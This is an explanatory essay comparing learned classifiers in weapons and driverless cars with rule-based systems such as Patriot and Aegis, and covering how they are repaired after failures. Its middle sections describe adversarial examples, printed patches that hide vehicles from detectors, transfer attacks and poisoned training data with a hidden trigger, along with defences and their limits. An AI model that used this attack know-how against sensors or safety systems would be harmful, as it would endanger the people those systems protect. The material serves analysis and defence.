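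The old accidents reveal some weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. A stray military IFF reply helped convince the crew of the Vincennes that an airliner was a fighter, and an enemy could send such a reply on purpose.

Armed forces were used to tricks of this kind. Jamming drowns a radar or radio in noise, chaff is a cloud of metal strips that produces false radar echoes, and a decoy imitates a real target. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report for the American think tank RAND Corporation, takes the Second World War as its precedent. The Allied and Axis powers kept inventing radars and devices to defeat them. It mattered how quickly each side noticed that the enemy had beaten one of its devices and replaced that device with a new one.

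These tricks mostly work on the sensor. If a radar receives only noise, a learned model has no more information than a set of rules would, so the rule-based precedent applies directly to machine learning.

An enemy pilot who knew the friendly corridors and the speed limit could have earned points under Patriot's scoring system by flying like a friendly aircraft, at least until the crew programmed in new corridors.

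### Small changes that flip a label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a learned model misclassifies it. In the strict sense the alteration must also be small. If *f* is the classifier and *x* is a picture it labels correctly, the attacker looks for a change *d* such that:

> *f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*), where no pixel changes by more than a limit ε

For a pattern printed on paper, the limit is on the area instead. The attacker can change the pixels that show a car's roof by any amount, but no others.

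The toy classifier that used only speed and angle of descent is quite robust to small changes. The object at 900 m/s and 60 degrees scored only 0.6 above the threshold for a missile, but to avoid being classified as one, it would have to fly 150 m/s slower or descend 12 degrees less steeply, which might spoil its attack.

A picture has far more inputs. Suppose it has 10,000 pixels, and that changing any one of them by the permitted amount moves the score by 0.001 in one direction or the other. The total effect depends on whether the changes work together:

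> Random changes: typically about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1
>
> Changes that all push the same way: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If the image's score is 3 away from the boundary between two labels, random noise will almost never flip the label, but a deliberately chosen change of the same size easily will. Real networks do not simply add up their pixels, so this is only a rough approximation, but it does explain why a model can pass many tests with noisy images and still be easy to fool.

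Hand-written software that takes whole images as input may have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that features designed by engineers are also vulnerable to changes in individual pixels.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe another explanation, that classifiers rely partly on patterns people cannot see. These patterns help identify objects even in new collections of pictures, but an attacker can alter them without changing anything a person would notice. Engineers can train a model to ignore them, although this makes it somewhat less accurate.

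This would also explain why one alteration often works on several models, which researchers call transfer. Models trained for the same task tend to learn some of the same patterns. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a simple network that sorted small photographs into ten categories, varying how much the attacker knew:

| What the attacker knew | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| (No attack) | 73% |
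| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Guessing would give about 10%. Keeping the network secret therefore helped the defender very little. However, the attacker could alter every pixel directly, which nobody can do to a camera's view of a real tank.

A pattern made to fool one network is less reliable against a very different one. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested detectors that find cars in overhead pictures. Such detectors usually report an object when their confidence is above 0.50. The researchers digitally added to the pictures a pattern made for one large network. Average confidence that a car was present fell from 0.96 to 0.36 in a copy of that network that engineers had adapted to the site, but only from 0.66 to 0.55 in a much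 smaller and newer network.

A model adapted from a public one is the more worrying case for an army. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, point out that developers often start from one of a few public models and adapt only a small part of it. An enemy can download the same model and look for weaknesses without access to the weapon. An enemy would have needed a spy, a captured battery or many observed engagements to find the weaknesses in Patriot's rules.

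### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. For instance, the attacker might add pictures of tanks with a white triangle on the turret, all labelled "truck". The model could then do well in every test, because no test picture contains the triangle, but still classify a tank as a truck whenever the enemy paints the triangle on its turret.

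Rule-based software has no training data for an enemy to poison, so the nearest equivalent is a spy who alters the program. A reviewer can compare the program with an approved copy, and can do the same with a machine-learning model's weights. But if the enemy poisoned the data before training, the approved weights already contain the fault.

An enemy might be able to influence the training data without having access to it. Armies photograph enemy vehicles wherever they can, and the enemy has some control over what those armies see.

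The evidence for the threat of data poisoning is much thinner than for adversarial examples. *saber securing artificial intelligence for battlefield effective robustness* (Lifeboat Foundation, 2025), which reposts a description of an American defence research programme, says that research has confirmed the "theoretical risks" of poisoning. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a US Marine Corps staff college paper, compared poisoning with adversarial examples, but only on simulated data.

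Ordinary hacking may be the bigger danger, and rule-based weapons face it too. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), someone who already has access to a computer system will often find a conventional cyber attack on its AI more practical than a mathematical one. Zhang and colleagues add that an intruder in a military network could do more destructive things than alter pictures.

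### Printed patterns on real vehicles

An attacker who wants to fool a camera without hacking it has to change the scene. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) tested this with printed paper patterns placed on or around real cars. Cameras filmed the cars from about 40 metres above a side street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. With a pattern on the roof, the detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level in the street. In the car park it fell to between 21% and 75%, depending on the car and the light.

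Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, reproduce these results alongside their own digital tests. In the digital tests, patterns on the ground around a car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for a pattern on the roof. In the street, the ground patterns were weaker than the roof patterns, cutting confidence by 57% for one car and 25% for another, so an army that tested only on a computer would have prepared for the less effective attack. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placement and changes in the camera's view spoil a pattern on the ground, while one on the roof moves with the car.

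Simulated weather reduced the effect of the roof pattern from 73% to 64%, but it also made the detector considerably worse at finding cars with no pattern, which offset some of the benefit to the defender.

Wang and colleagues put printed patterns on car roofs in the same street set-up and compared three detectors:

| Detector | Confidence without a pattern | With a printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
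| Not adapted to the street | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Adapted with pictures of the street | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Trained with a new defence | 0.92 | 0.75 |

A RAND team got a very different result in the Californian desert. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues fixed patterns about 1.2 metres square to a Jeep and followed it with a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres). They could not find a single frame in which a pattern worked as intended. In the RAND report on these tests, however, Zhang and colleagues say that the patterns confused the detectors about the Jeep's outline at around 100 feet, but had no effect higher up because the camera could no longer resolve them.

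Size was probably a large part of the problem. When Hartnett and colleagues inserted a pattern digitally and shrank it to 89.5% of its size, the effect disappeared. But height alone can't explain why the desert patterns failed, since the street and car park patterns worked from 130 to 200 feet. The desert patterns were also meant mainly to cause false detections and distract the detector from other objects nearby, rather than to hide the vehicle underneath. Their makers had used pictures from other places, whereas the attacker in Wang and colleagues' tests had pictures from the same street camera.

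Together, these tests suggest that a printed pattern can work well if the attacker knows roughly how the target will look to the camera. That is realistic for a fixed camera at a checkpoint, but much less so for a camera on an aircraft that can vary its height and angle.

### Cheaper ways to fool a machine

In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a robot that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had trained to detect people. Business Insider reports that a team of Marines spent six days helping to train it. Eight of them then tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and another walked holding fir branches.

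The Marines fooled the model without needing to know anything about its weights. They avoided looking like the people it had learned to recognise, deliberately creating the kind of unfamiliar condition that can also cause models to fail by accident. Their ruses were not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the changes were enormous and a human sentry would have noticed Marines giggling inside a box. CSET's *Hacking AI* notes more generally that some attacks on learned models require little or no access to the victim's system.

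The story is an anecdote that Scharre got from a source whom HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* identifies only as "Phil". The published excerpts don't give the robot's detection rate for people who walked up normally, so we can't tell how much the ruses reduced it.

Sceptics argue that an enemy has little reason to bother with mathematical attacks when crude ones will do. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this in software that identifies speakers by their voices. The software was right 82% of the time on normal recordings and 70% after a mathematical attack. Adding static reduced its accuracy to 56%, and slightly lowering the sampling rate, which a listener would not notice, reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the mathematical attack was designed to fool software that turns speech into text.

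They also simulated an old trick against a learned model, using small metal reflectors that show up as bright spots on radar pictures. Placing reflectors on vehicles lowered the model's detection score from 57% to 32%, but scattering them at random around the scene made no difference. After retraining on pictures that included the reflectors, the model scored 56%, so the trick would work only until the other side noticed it and retrained its model.

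Several sensors make deception harder, since a pattern that fools a camera does nothing to a radar. So does video. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a pattern worked 99% of the time, the detector would still identify the vehicle correctly about once every 3.3 seconds. That fits a camera taking 30 frames a second:

> 30 frames × 0.01 = 0.3 correct detections a second, or one every 3.3 seconds

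This is too optimistic for the defender, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so the detector may miss the vehicle in many frames in a row.

The RAND report also covered only attempts to hide something. Making something harmless look like a target may be worse for an autonomous weapon, because the weapon could waste its missiles or attack civilians. Zhang and colleagues mention a well-known laboratory example, a 3D-printed turtle that image-recognition software labelled a rifle, but they left decoys for later research. We can therefore learn little about this danger from their doubts about hiding.

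### Defences in 2026

Some defences try to find suspicious patterns and cover them. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, such a program found and covered only one of two patterns, and the detector still missed the car with the covered pattern. Other defences compress the picture to destroy fine detail, but attackers can make their patterns smooth enough to survive compression. A third approach combines the detector's results from many noisy copies of the picture, which can mean running the detector thousands of times per frame.

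These methods left average confidence at no more than 0.30 against digital patterns designed with knowledge of the adapted detector, whereas Wang and colleagues' method reached 0.62. They train the detector partly on pictures in which everything except the cars is black and the cars carry patches of random colours. The detector therefore learns to recognise cars without relying on the background, and despite unusual patterns on the roof.

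This is progress, but the margin is narrow. The strongest variant of the attack tested reduced confidence to 0.48, just under the usual threshold for reporting a car. The average of 0.75 for printed patterns had a standard deviation of 0.23, so the detector probably still missed some cars. The main digital tests used only 63 pictures, all from one street.

Other defences reduce accuracy more. Wang and colleagues report that training a model directly on altered pictures can lower its accuracy on ordinary ones by up to 20%. Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels in a way that an attacker would find hard to copy, which made attacks much less effective but also reduced the model's accuracy by 20%. They also tried keeping spare models in case an enemy stole the one in use. Each spare was trained on only a third of the data, and its accuracy under attack was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for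 a single model trained on all of it.

If a defence against deception made a model's ordinary mistakes more common, an army would face those extra mistakes every day, whether or not anyone attacked the model. In airspace as full of friendly aircraft as Iraq's in 2003, they could kill more people than the deception would have.

### Decoys as a precedent

Decoys and jamming are a fair precedent for attacks on a weapon's sensors and for how each side then adapts. They are a poorer guide to attacks that fool only the software. A good dummy tank may deceive both the model and the person checking its labels, but when a printed pattern on a car's roof fools the model, a person looking at the same picture would see the pattern and still recognise the car.

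Whether a human check solves this problem depends on which pictures people see. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues studied, an army has far too many pictures for its analysts, so they review only those in which the software has found something. They could catch a turtle labelled as a rifle, but they would never see a picture of a vehicle hidden from the software. The older cases understate this risk, because the Patriot and Aegis crews were at least looking at the track that the system or their colleagues had got wrong.

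Experience with older systems may overstate the risk from jamming. In the 2024 talk *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre notes that most drones in Ukraine have remote pilots and depend completely on their radio links. A drone that recognises targets with a learned model could continue after an enemy jammed the link, but nobody could then check its picture and call off an attack on a decoy.

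## Repairing a system after it fails: patches and retraining

Once an army knows that its weapon mislabels something, by accident or because an enemy arranged it, it has to change the weapon. People often assume that rule-based software is much easier to repair than a learned model, because an engineer can find and correct a faulty line but nobody can find a faulty weight. Step by step, the two repairs look like this:

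| Step | Written rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | Trace the failure to a line of code | Collect inputs that the model gets wrong |
| Change the software | Rewrite the line | Label more examples of that kind and retrain |
| Test it | Test the changed part and whatever depends on it | Test everything, since any weight may have changed |
| Distribute it | Send new code to every unit | Send new weights to every unit |

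Retraining can start from scratch or continue from the existing weights, which engineers call fine-tuning. The last step is the same for both kinds of software. Written rules have a clear advantage in the other three in theory, but the repairs to Patriot and Aegis were less straightforward than the steps in the table.

### The Patriot clock

The clock error at Dhahran should have cancelled out between one radar pulse and the next. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a July 1992 article in a mathematicians' newsletter, explains why it did not.

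During the Gulf conflict, engineers changed the software several times so that it could cope with fast ballistic missiles. According to Skeel, one of these changes added a subroutine, a reusable piece of code, that converted the clock's count into seconds more accurately. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, but the engineers did not insert it in all of them. The software could then subtract a time converted the old way from a time converted the new way:

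> Both times converted the old way: error ≈ 0.00000095 × time between the pulses
>
> One old, one new: error ≈ 0.00000095 × time since the computer started

For pulses one second apart, the first error is about a millionth of a second, during which a Scud travels less than two millimetres. The second error grows to the full third of a second after 100 hours.

If Skeel is right, an incomplete repair caused the failure at Dhahran. Engineers call this kind of fault a regression, meaning a new fault in something that worked before a software change. Skeel does not say who answered his inquiries, and GAO does not mention the subroutine. But his account explains why the errors stopped cancelling, which GAO's does not, so it is probably correct.

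The engineers could have searched the program for every use of the old conversion. The search would have been tedious because the program was in assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions, but they could have completed it and known it was complete. A test might not have revealed a use they had missed, since the fault has almost no effect on a battery that has just been switched on.

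The next correction was much better, but it reached Dhahran a day too late. The Patriot Project Office released it on 16 February 1991, five days after receiving the Israeli measurements, and delivery took another ten days. Army officials told GAO that they had needed time to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. *Machine Failing* says instead that the correction was a low priority because specialists did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long. Both may be true, since officials who did not expect such long runs had little reason to speed up delivery.

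Even after a battery received new software, its crew had to shut the Patriot down for at least one to two hours to install it. The Project Office changed the software six times between August 1990 and February 1991. A commander who expected Scuds might reasonably have put off an update. In this case, though, the shutdown would have helped even without the new software, because restarting the computer also reset the clock.

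GAO's staff later checked the correction by doing the key calculations themselves for longer running times. The Army also ran an endurance test to find out whether running the system for long periods caused other problems. The calculations could show that the clock error was gone at any running time, but the test could reveal only other faults that appeared while it lasted.

### Aegis after the Gettysburg

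The US Navy's repairs after the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet in December 2024 were slower and more expensive. A Navy officer told TWZ that the fault in how Aegis worked with the IFF system was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The Navy had also found several other faults in the Aegis code while more than 30 of its warships were fighting in the region. By the time it released its investigation in 2025, it had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The officer said the software repairs were still under way.

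The $55 million covers Aegis deficiencies in general, so we can't tell from it what the IFF repair cost. Still, it suggests that repairing written rules takes more than finding a line and changing it. The Gettysburg's IFF faults were intermittent, and engineers have trouble tracing a fault they cannot reproduce. A learned classifier's errors may be easier to reproduce. If the ship recorded the classifier's input, engineers can run it through the same weights and get the same wrong label every time. They still won't know which weights to change, but they will have a failing example to work with.

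### New errors after retraining

A retrained model can be better on average and still get some things wrong that its predecessor got right. Engineers call each of these a negative flip. If *f* is the old model, *g* is its replacement and *y* is the correct label for an input *x*, then:

> Negative flip rate = share of inputs where *f*(*x*) = *y* but *g*(*x*) ≠ *y*
>
> Positive flip rate = share of inputs where *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* but *g*(*x*) = *y*
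>
> Change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

Suppose that retraining raises a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 92%. Out of every 100 inputs, the results might be:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 87 | 3 |
| **Old model wrong** | 5 | 5 |

Accuracy rose by two points because the new model gets five inputs right that the old one got wrong, and three wrong that the old one got right. Three of the new model's eight errors are therefore in cases that its users had learned to trust. The two accuracies alone would not have revealed this, because they are compatible with a negative flip rate anywhere from 0%, if the new model keeps everything the old one got right, to 8%, if all its errors are new.

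The average also counts all errors equally. If the five newly correct inputs are trucks that the old model misclassified as tanks, and the three newly wrong ones are ambulances that the new model misclassifies as tanks, most people would prefer the old model.

Flips happen because a model uses the same weights for many different inputs. The toy classifier from earlier labels a track a missile if 0.004 × speed + 0.05 × angle of descent is above 6. A jet diving vertically at 400 m/s scores 6.1, so the classifier wrongly labels it a missile. Suppose that retraining on such dives lowers the second weight from 0.05 to 0.045:

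| Track | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Jet, 400 m/s, 90 degrees | 6.10 (missile, wrong) | 5.65 (aircraft, right) |
| Missile, 850 m/s, 55 degrees | 6.15 (missile, right) | 5.88 (aircraft, wrong) |

The repair stops the system from engaging the jet but also makes it miss a missile. An engineer could work this out on paper if the model had two weights, but with millions of weights, the engineer has to run the old and new models on a large collection of tracks and list the tracks they classify differently.

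The list can include only inputs that someone recorded, so its value depends on how well the collection represents actual use. If 3,000 representative inputs produce no negative flips, the rate in use is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for any other failure rate.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can do much more damage than this. The fitting procedure changes the weights to reduce the error on the examples it is given. If these are all new, the procedure doesn't account for errors on the old ones, so the model can lose what it learned from them. If engineers fine-tuned the toy classifier on nothing but diving jets, for example, every correct answer would be "aircraft". The procedure could then eliminate all errors on those examples by lowering both weights until the classifier never labelled anything a missile. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic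 forgetting.

The simplest precaution is to mix old examples with the new ones. Engineers can also penalise large changes to the weights, or penalise the new model for disagreeing with the old one where the old one was right. But mixing works only if the army kept the old data, and the penalties can stop the model from learning the correction properly.

The 2026 studies of infrared and radar recognition found mixed results from adding data. Eker and colleagues retrained a vehicle detector with pictures from new conditions, and it did not get worse at its original task. However, an unchanged average can hide individual answers that went from right to wrong and others that went from wrong to right. In Shaya's tests, networks trained on steep-angle images of only some vehicles were worse at recognising the other vehicles from that angle than networks trained on no steep-angle images. An army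 that repaired its model with pictures of its own vehicles could therefore make the model worse at recognising the enemy's.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Matching the old model on the standard test does not show that a retrained model is safe, because two models can agree on every test case and disagree on others. Suppose that every missile in the data is faster than 1,000 m/s and descends at more than 30 degrees, while every aircraft is slower than 600 m/s and descends at less than 20 degrees. A classifier that uses only speed, with a threshold of 800 m/s, and one that uses only angle, with a threshold of 25 degrees, both get every case right. They disagree about a jet diving at 60 degrees, which the data do not contain.

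Training could produce either classifier, depending on the starting weights or the order of the examples. Real networks can fit the same data in far more ways. Two of the *ATRNet-STAR* radar networks scored nearly the same in familiar conditions but differed more in new scenes, though their designs also differed.

Rewriting one rule in a program leaves the text of the other rules unchanged. This is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the program will behave as before. According to Skeel, Patriot's new subroutine was more accurate than the code it replaced, but tracking worsened because other code still used the old conversion.

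### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has left an unusually public record of an attempt to repair software that includes learned models. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that the cause was a regression. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the problem before a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that release, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

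In its account, Waymo does not say whether the new predictions came from a retrained model or from rewritten code. Either way, the fault closely resembles the one Skeel describes, because engineers changed one part of a program and another part that depended on it went wrong.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October while investigating why the cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October the company decided to send out a correction without waiting for its next regular release. It installed the correction on all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case on 22 September. Waymo filed the recall in December, after every car had the new software.

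The violations continued after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In a letter that NHTSA has published, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after that date. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the correction, but that can't explain the incidents of January 2026. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by then.

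At least one of the January incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation board, describes how a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car's software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

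The school district counted this as another violation after the repair, but it is not evidence that the November correction failed to do what its engineers intended. Patriot's repairs are similarly hard to judge, because Hawley attributed much of the friendly fire in the 2006 tests to the crews. Anyone who judges a repair by counting accidents needs to know what caused each one.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. However, violations had longer to accumulate after the correction, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the inquiry came almost a year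 after the correction. To compare the two periods, we would need the number of violations per school bus encounter, which nobody has published.

Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If that covers about 20 weeks of school, the citation rate is probably below 0.15 a week (3 ÷ 20, at 95% confidence). The Austin district alone had recorded an average of 1.5 violations a week the previous autumn. This would be a large improvement, but citations are an incomplete measure because police do not see every violation, and the first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation. Most likely, the November correction removed one cause and later changes or better remote assistance dealt with others, though NHTSA's inquiry may show otherwise.

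### Repairs that leave the weights alone

Engineers can also put a written rule around a learned model. For the diving jet, they could keep the original weights and add a line that labels anything slower than 500 m/s an aircraft. The jet would get the right label, and the missile at 850 m/s would keep its own. A reviewer can see at once that the rule changes nothing above 500 m/s, and that the system would now call every cruise missile below that speed an aircraft.

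A rule about speed is easy to apply because radar measures speed, but many useful rules depend on something that the software must first recognise. Waymo's correction was meant to stop its cars from prioritising clearing the way when they should stay still for a school bus. However it was implemented, the correction could only work when the system had correctly identified a school bus with active signals. On 12 January, the system got the wrong answer about whether it was facing one.

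Another option is to use the system in fewer places. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because its cars might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. The company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a correction, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

A restriction like this is quick and nearly certain to work, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone. Deciding when to lift it is difficult. Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of them drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's motor vehicle department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety",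 according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department barred them from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California will lift the ban once Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. Demonstrating this is harder while the cars are off the road, because the ban that prevents the failure also stops Waymo from collecting evidence that it is fixed. Waymo is responding by continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

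The most drastic repair is to withdraw the system from service. NHTSA (2026) lists another recall, of 3,791 Waymo systems that might slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. Waymo had given all affected vehicles an interim remedy, but in May it also paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

An army could do any of these things with a learned classifier. It could require a second sensor to confirm certain labels, allow the weapon only in terrain where somebody had tested it, or take it out of service. A taxi company that restricts its cars loses fares and makes journeys longer. Switching off an air-defence battery leaves a city or a base exposed, and the enemy can choose that moment to attack. Commanders will therefore be under more pressure than Waymo was to lift a restriction early. Moving a battery from automatic to semi-automatic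 mode reduces protection less, but it helps only if the crew can recognise the labels that are wrong.

### Speed, certainty and proof

The older rule-based failures are a fair guide to how quickly a fix can reach a machine-learning system. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was waiting for its communications equipment, and a battery in that position could not have downloaded new weights any faster than new code. Waymo, which owns all its cars, took 12 days to update more than 3,000 of them. Fast delivery also means that a faulty release reaches everyone just as quickly.

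How long the correction takes depends on the failure. If an army already has thousands of recordings of the objects its model gets wrong, it may be able to retrain within days, without a redesign. In that case, Patriot's long history of half-finished corrections would overstate the difficulty. If the enemy has used a new decoy only once, an engineer might be able to write a rule from that one example, but a network usually needs many. The army would have to simulate the rest, and the simulated examples might not resemble the real decoy.

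Judging by the old cases alone, one would underestimate how hard it is to be sure that retraining has repaired a system. Patriot's engineers missed a place where the new subroutine was needed, but the number of places was finite, and a second engineer could have checked them all. With a retrained model, nobody can list all the inputs on which it will behave differently. Waymo's record suggests that in large systems with learned components, as in older systems, changing one component can also disrupt another.

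The two kinds of repair differ most in how testers can prove that they worked. GAO could confirm by arithmetic that the new conversion solved the clock problem. To show that a retrained model no longer makes a particular mistake, testers need examples of that mistake that the model did not train on. Suppose an army has 200 recordings of the failure and retrains the model on 150 of them. If the model then gets the other 50 right, it could still be failing on up to about 6% of such cases. Testing on more recordings would tighten that bound but leave fewer for training.

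Testers then have to repeat the rest of the evaluation, because their earlier results came from the old weights. With a rule-based system, they can keep the old results for any parts they can show the change does not affect. An army that retrained its classifier every month and wanted to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 each time would need about 3,000 new error-free trials a month for each set of conditions in which it planned to use the weapon.

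## Self-driving car failures as a closer comparison

Self-driving cars may be a better comparison than Patriot for a weapon with a learned classifier. They recognise objects with learned models and have only seconds to act around people, whereas the best-known weapon accidents involved hand-written rules. American law also requires car makers to report safety defects to a regulator, so Waymo's record is public, and investigators have published what some cars recorded before a crash. Armies rarely explain a weapon's faults in that much detail.

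These cars also contain a lot of hand-written software. In a common design, learned models turn sensor data into labelled objects, and other software, much of it hand-written, predicts where the objects will go and decides whether to brake. Either part, or the connection between them, could therefore cause a crash.

### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

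The car had radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software combined their data and labelled each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". This classifier was presumably learned, as most were by then. To predict an object's path, the software used a typical goal for the label, such as following the lane for a vehicle, together with the object's earlier positions. Stripped down, the second part works like this:

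> Velocity = change in position ÷ time between the two positions
>
> Predicted position = latest position + velocity × time ahead

When an object's label changed, the software no longer used its earlier positions. That left it with a single position, from which nobody can calculate a velocity. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was. The NTSB's timeline shows what this did to Herzberg's track:

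| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
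| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It had only their movement to predict whether they would cross, and it could use that only if the label stayed the same.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Uber's rule for emergencies covered situations that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² each second. In those situations, the software held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the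 car brake violently. The operator got no warning during that second. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. The car was doing 39 mph when it hit her.

The delay was a bad rule, but it was probably not the costliest one. From the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had braked at the full 7 m/s² from that moment:

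> Speed when the delay began = 43.2 mph ≈ 19.3 m/s
>
> Speed at impact = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s, or 18 mph

But under Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which was more time than it had left. Even without the delay, that limit meant the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within both limits. A correct prediction of her path at that point would have saved her, and for three seconds the software had been collecting and discarding the positions it needed to make one.

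The learned part therefore produced unstable labels, and the hand-written code made them deadly by treating each new label as a new object. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid a collision. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself on an accident it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual case.

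Testing the classifier alone would not necessarily have revealed the problem. If a classifier labels 95% of frames correctly at ten frames a second, and its errors are independent, the chance that it keeps the right label for five seconds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, so the label would change less often, but a tester who reported only "95% correct" would have left out how often it changed, which mattered to the path prediction.

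A weapon could easily have the same fault. If the label of a climbing aircraft alternated between "airliner" and "unknown", and hand-written software restarted the track each time, the system would lose the record of the aircraft's steady climb. In the nearest older parallel, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew of the Vincennes, if Dotterway is right. But a rule that compares altitude with a fixed threshold usually gives steadier labels than a learned model that classifies images, so the older cases probably understate this risk.

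Pausing to check for a false alarm makes a car more dangerous to a pedestrian because it delays braking, but it makes a missile battery less dangerous to a friendly jet because it delays firing. The RAF Board thought that Patriot's label for the Tornado would probably have changed if the crew had waited. So the danger of delayed braking doesn't show that weapons should never wait before acting.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had also recently cut its crews from two people to one, and had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's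 walk, that braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors would work perfectly, and it had an obvious interest in the result. Even so, the simulation is a reason to keep a simple, independent safeguard running beside a more complicated system.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors (GM), hit her too. It stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

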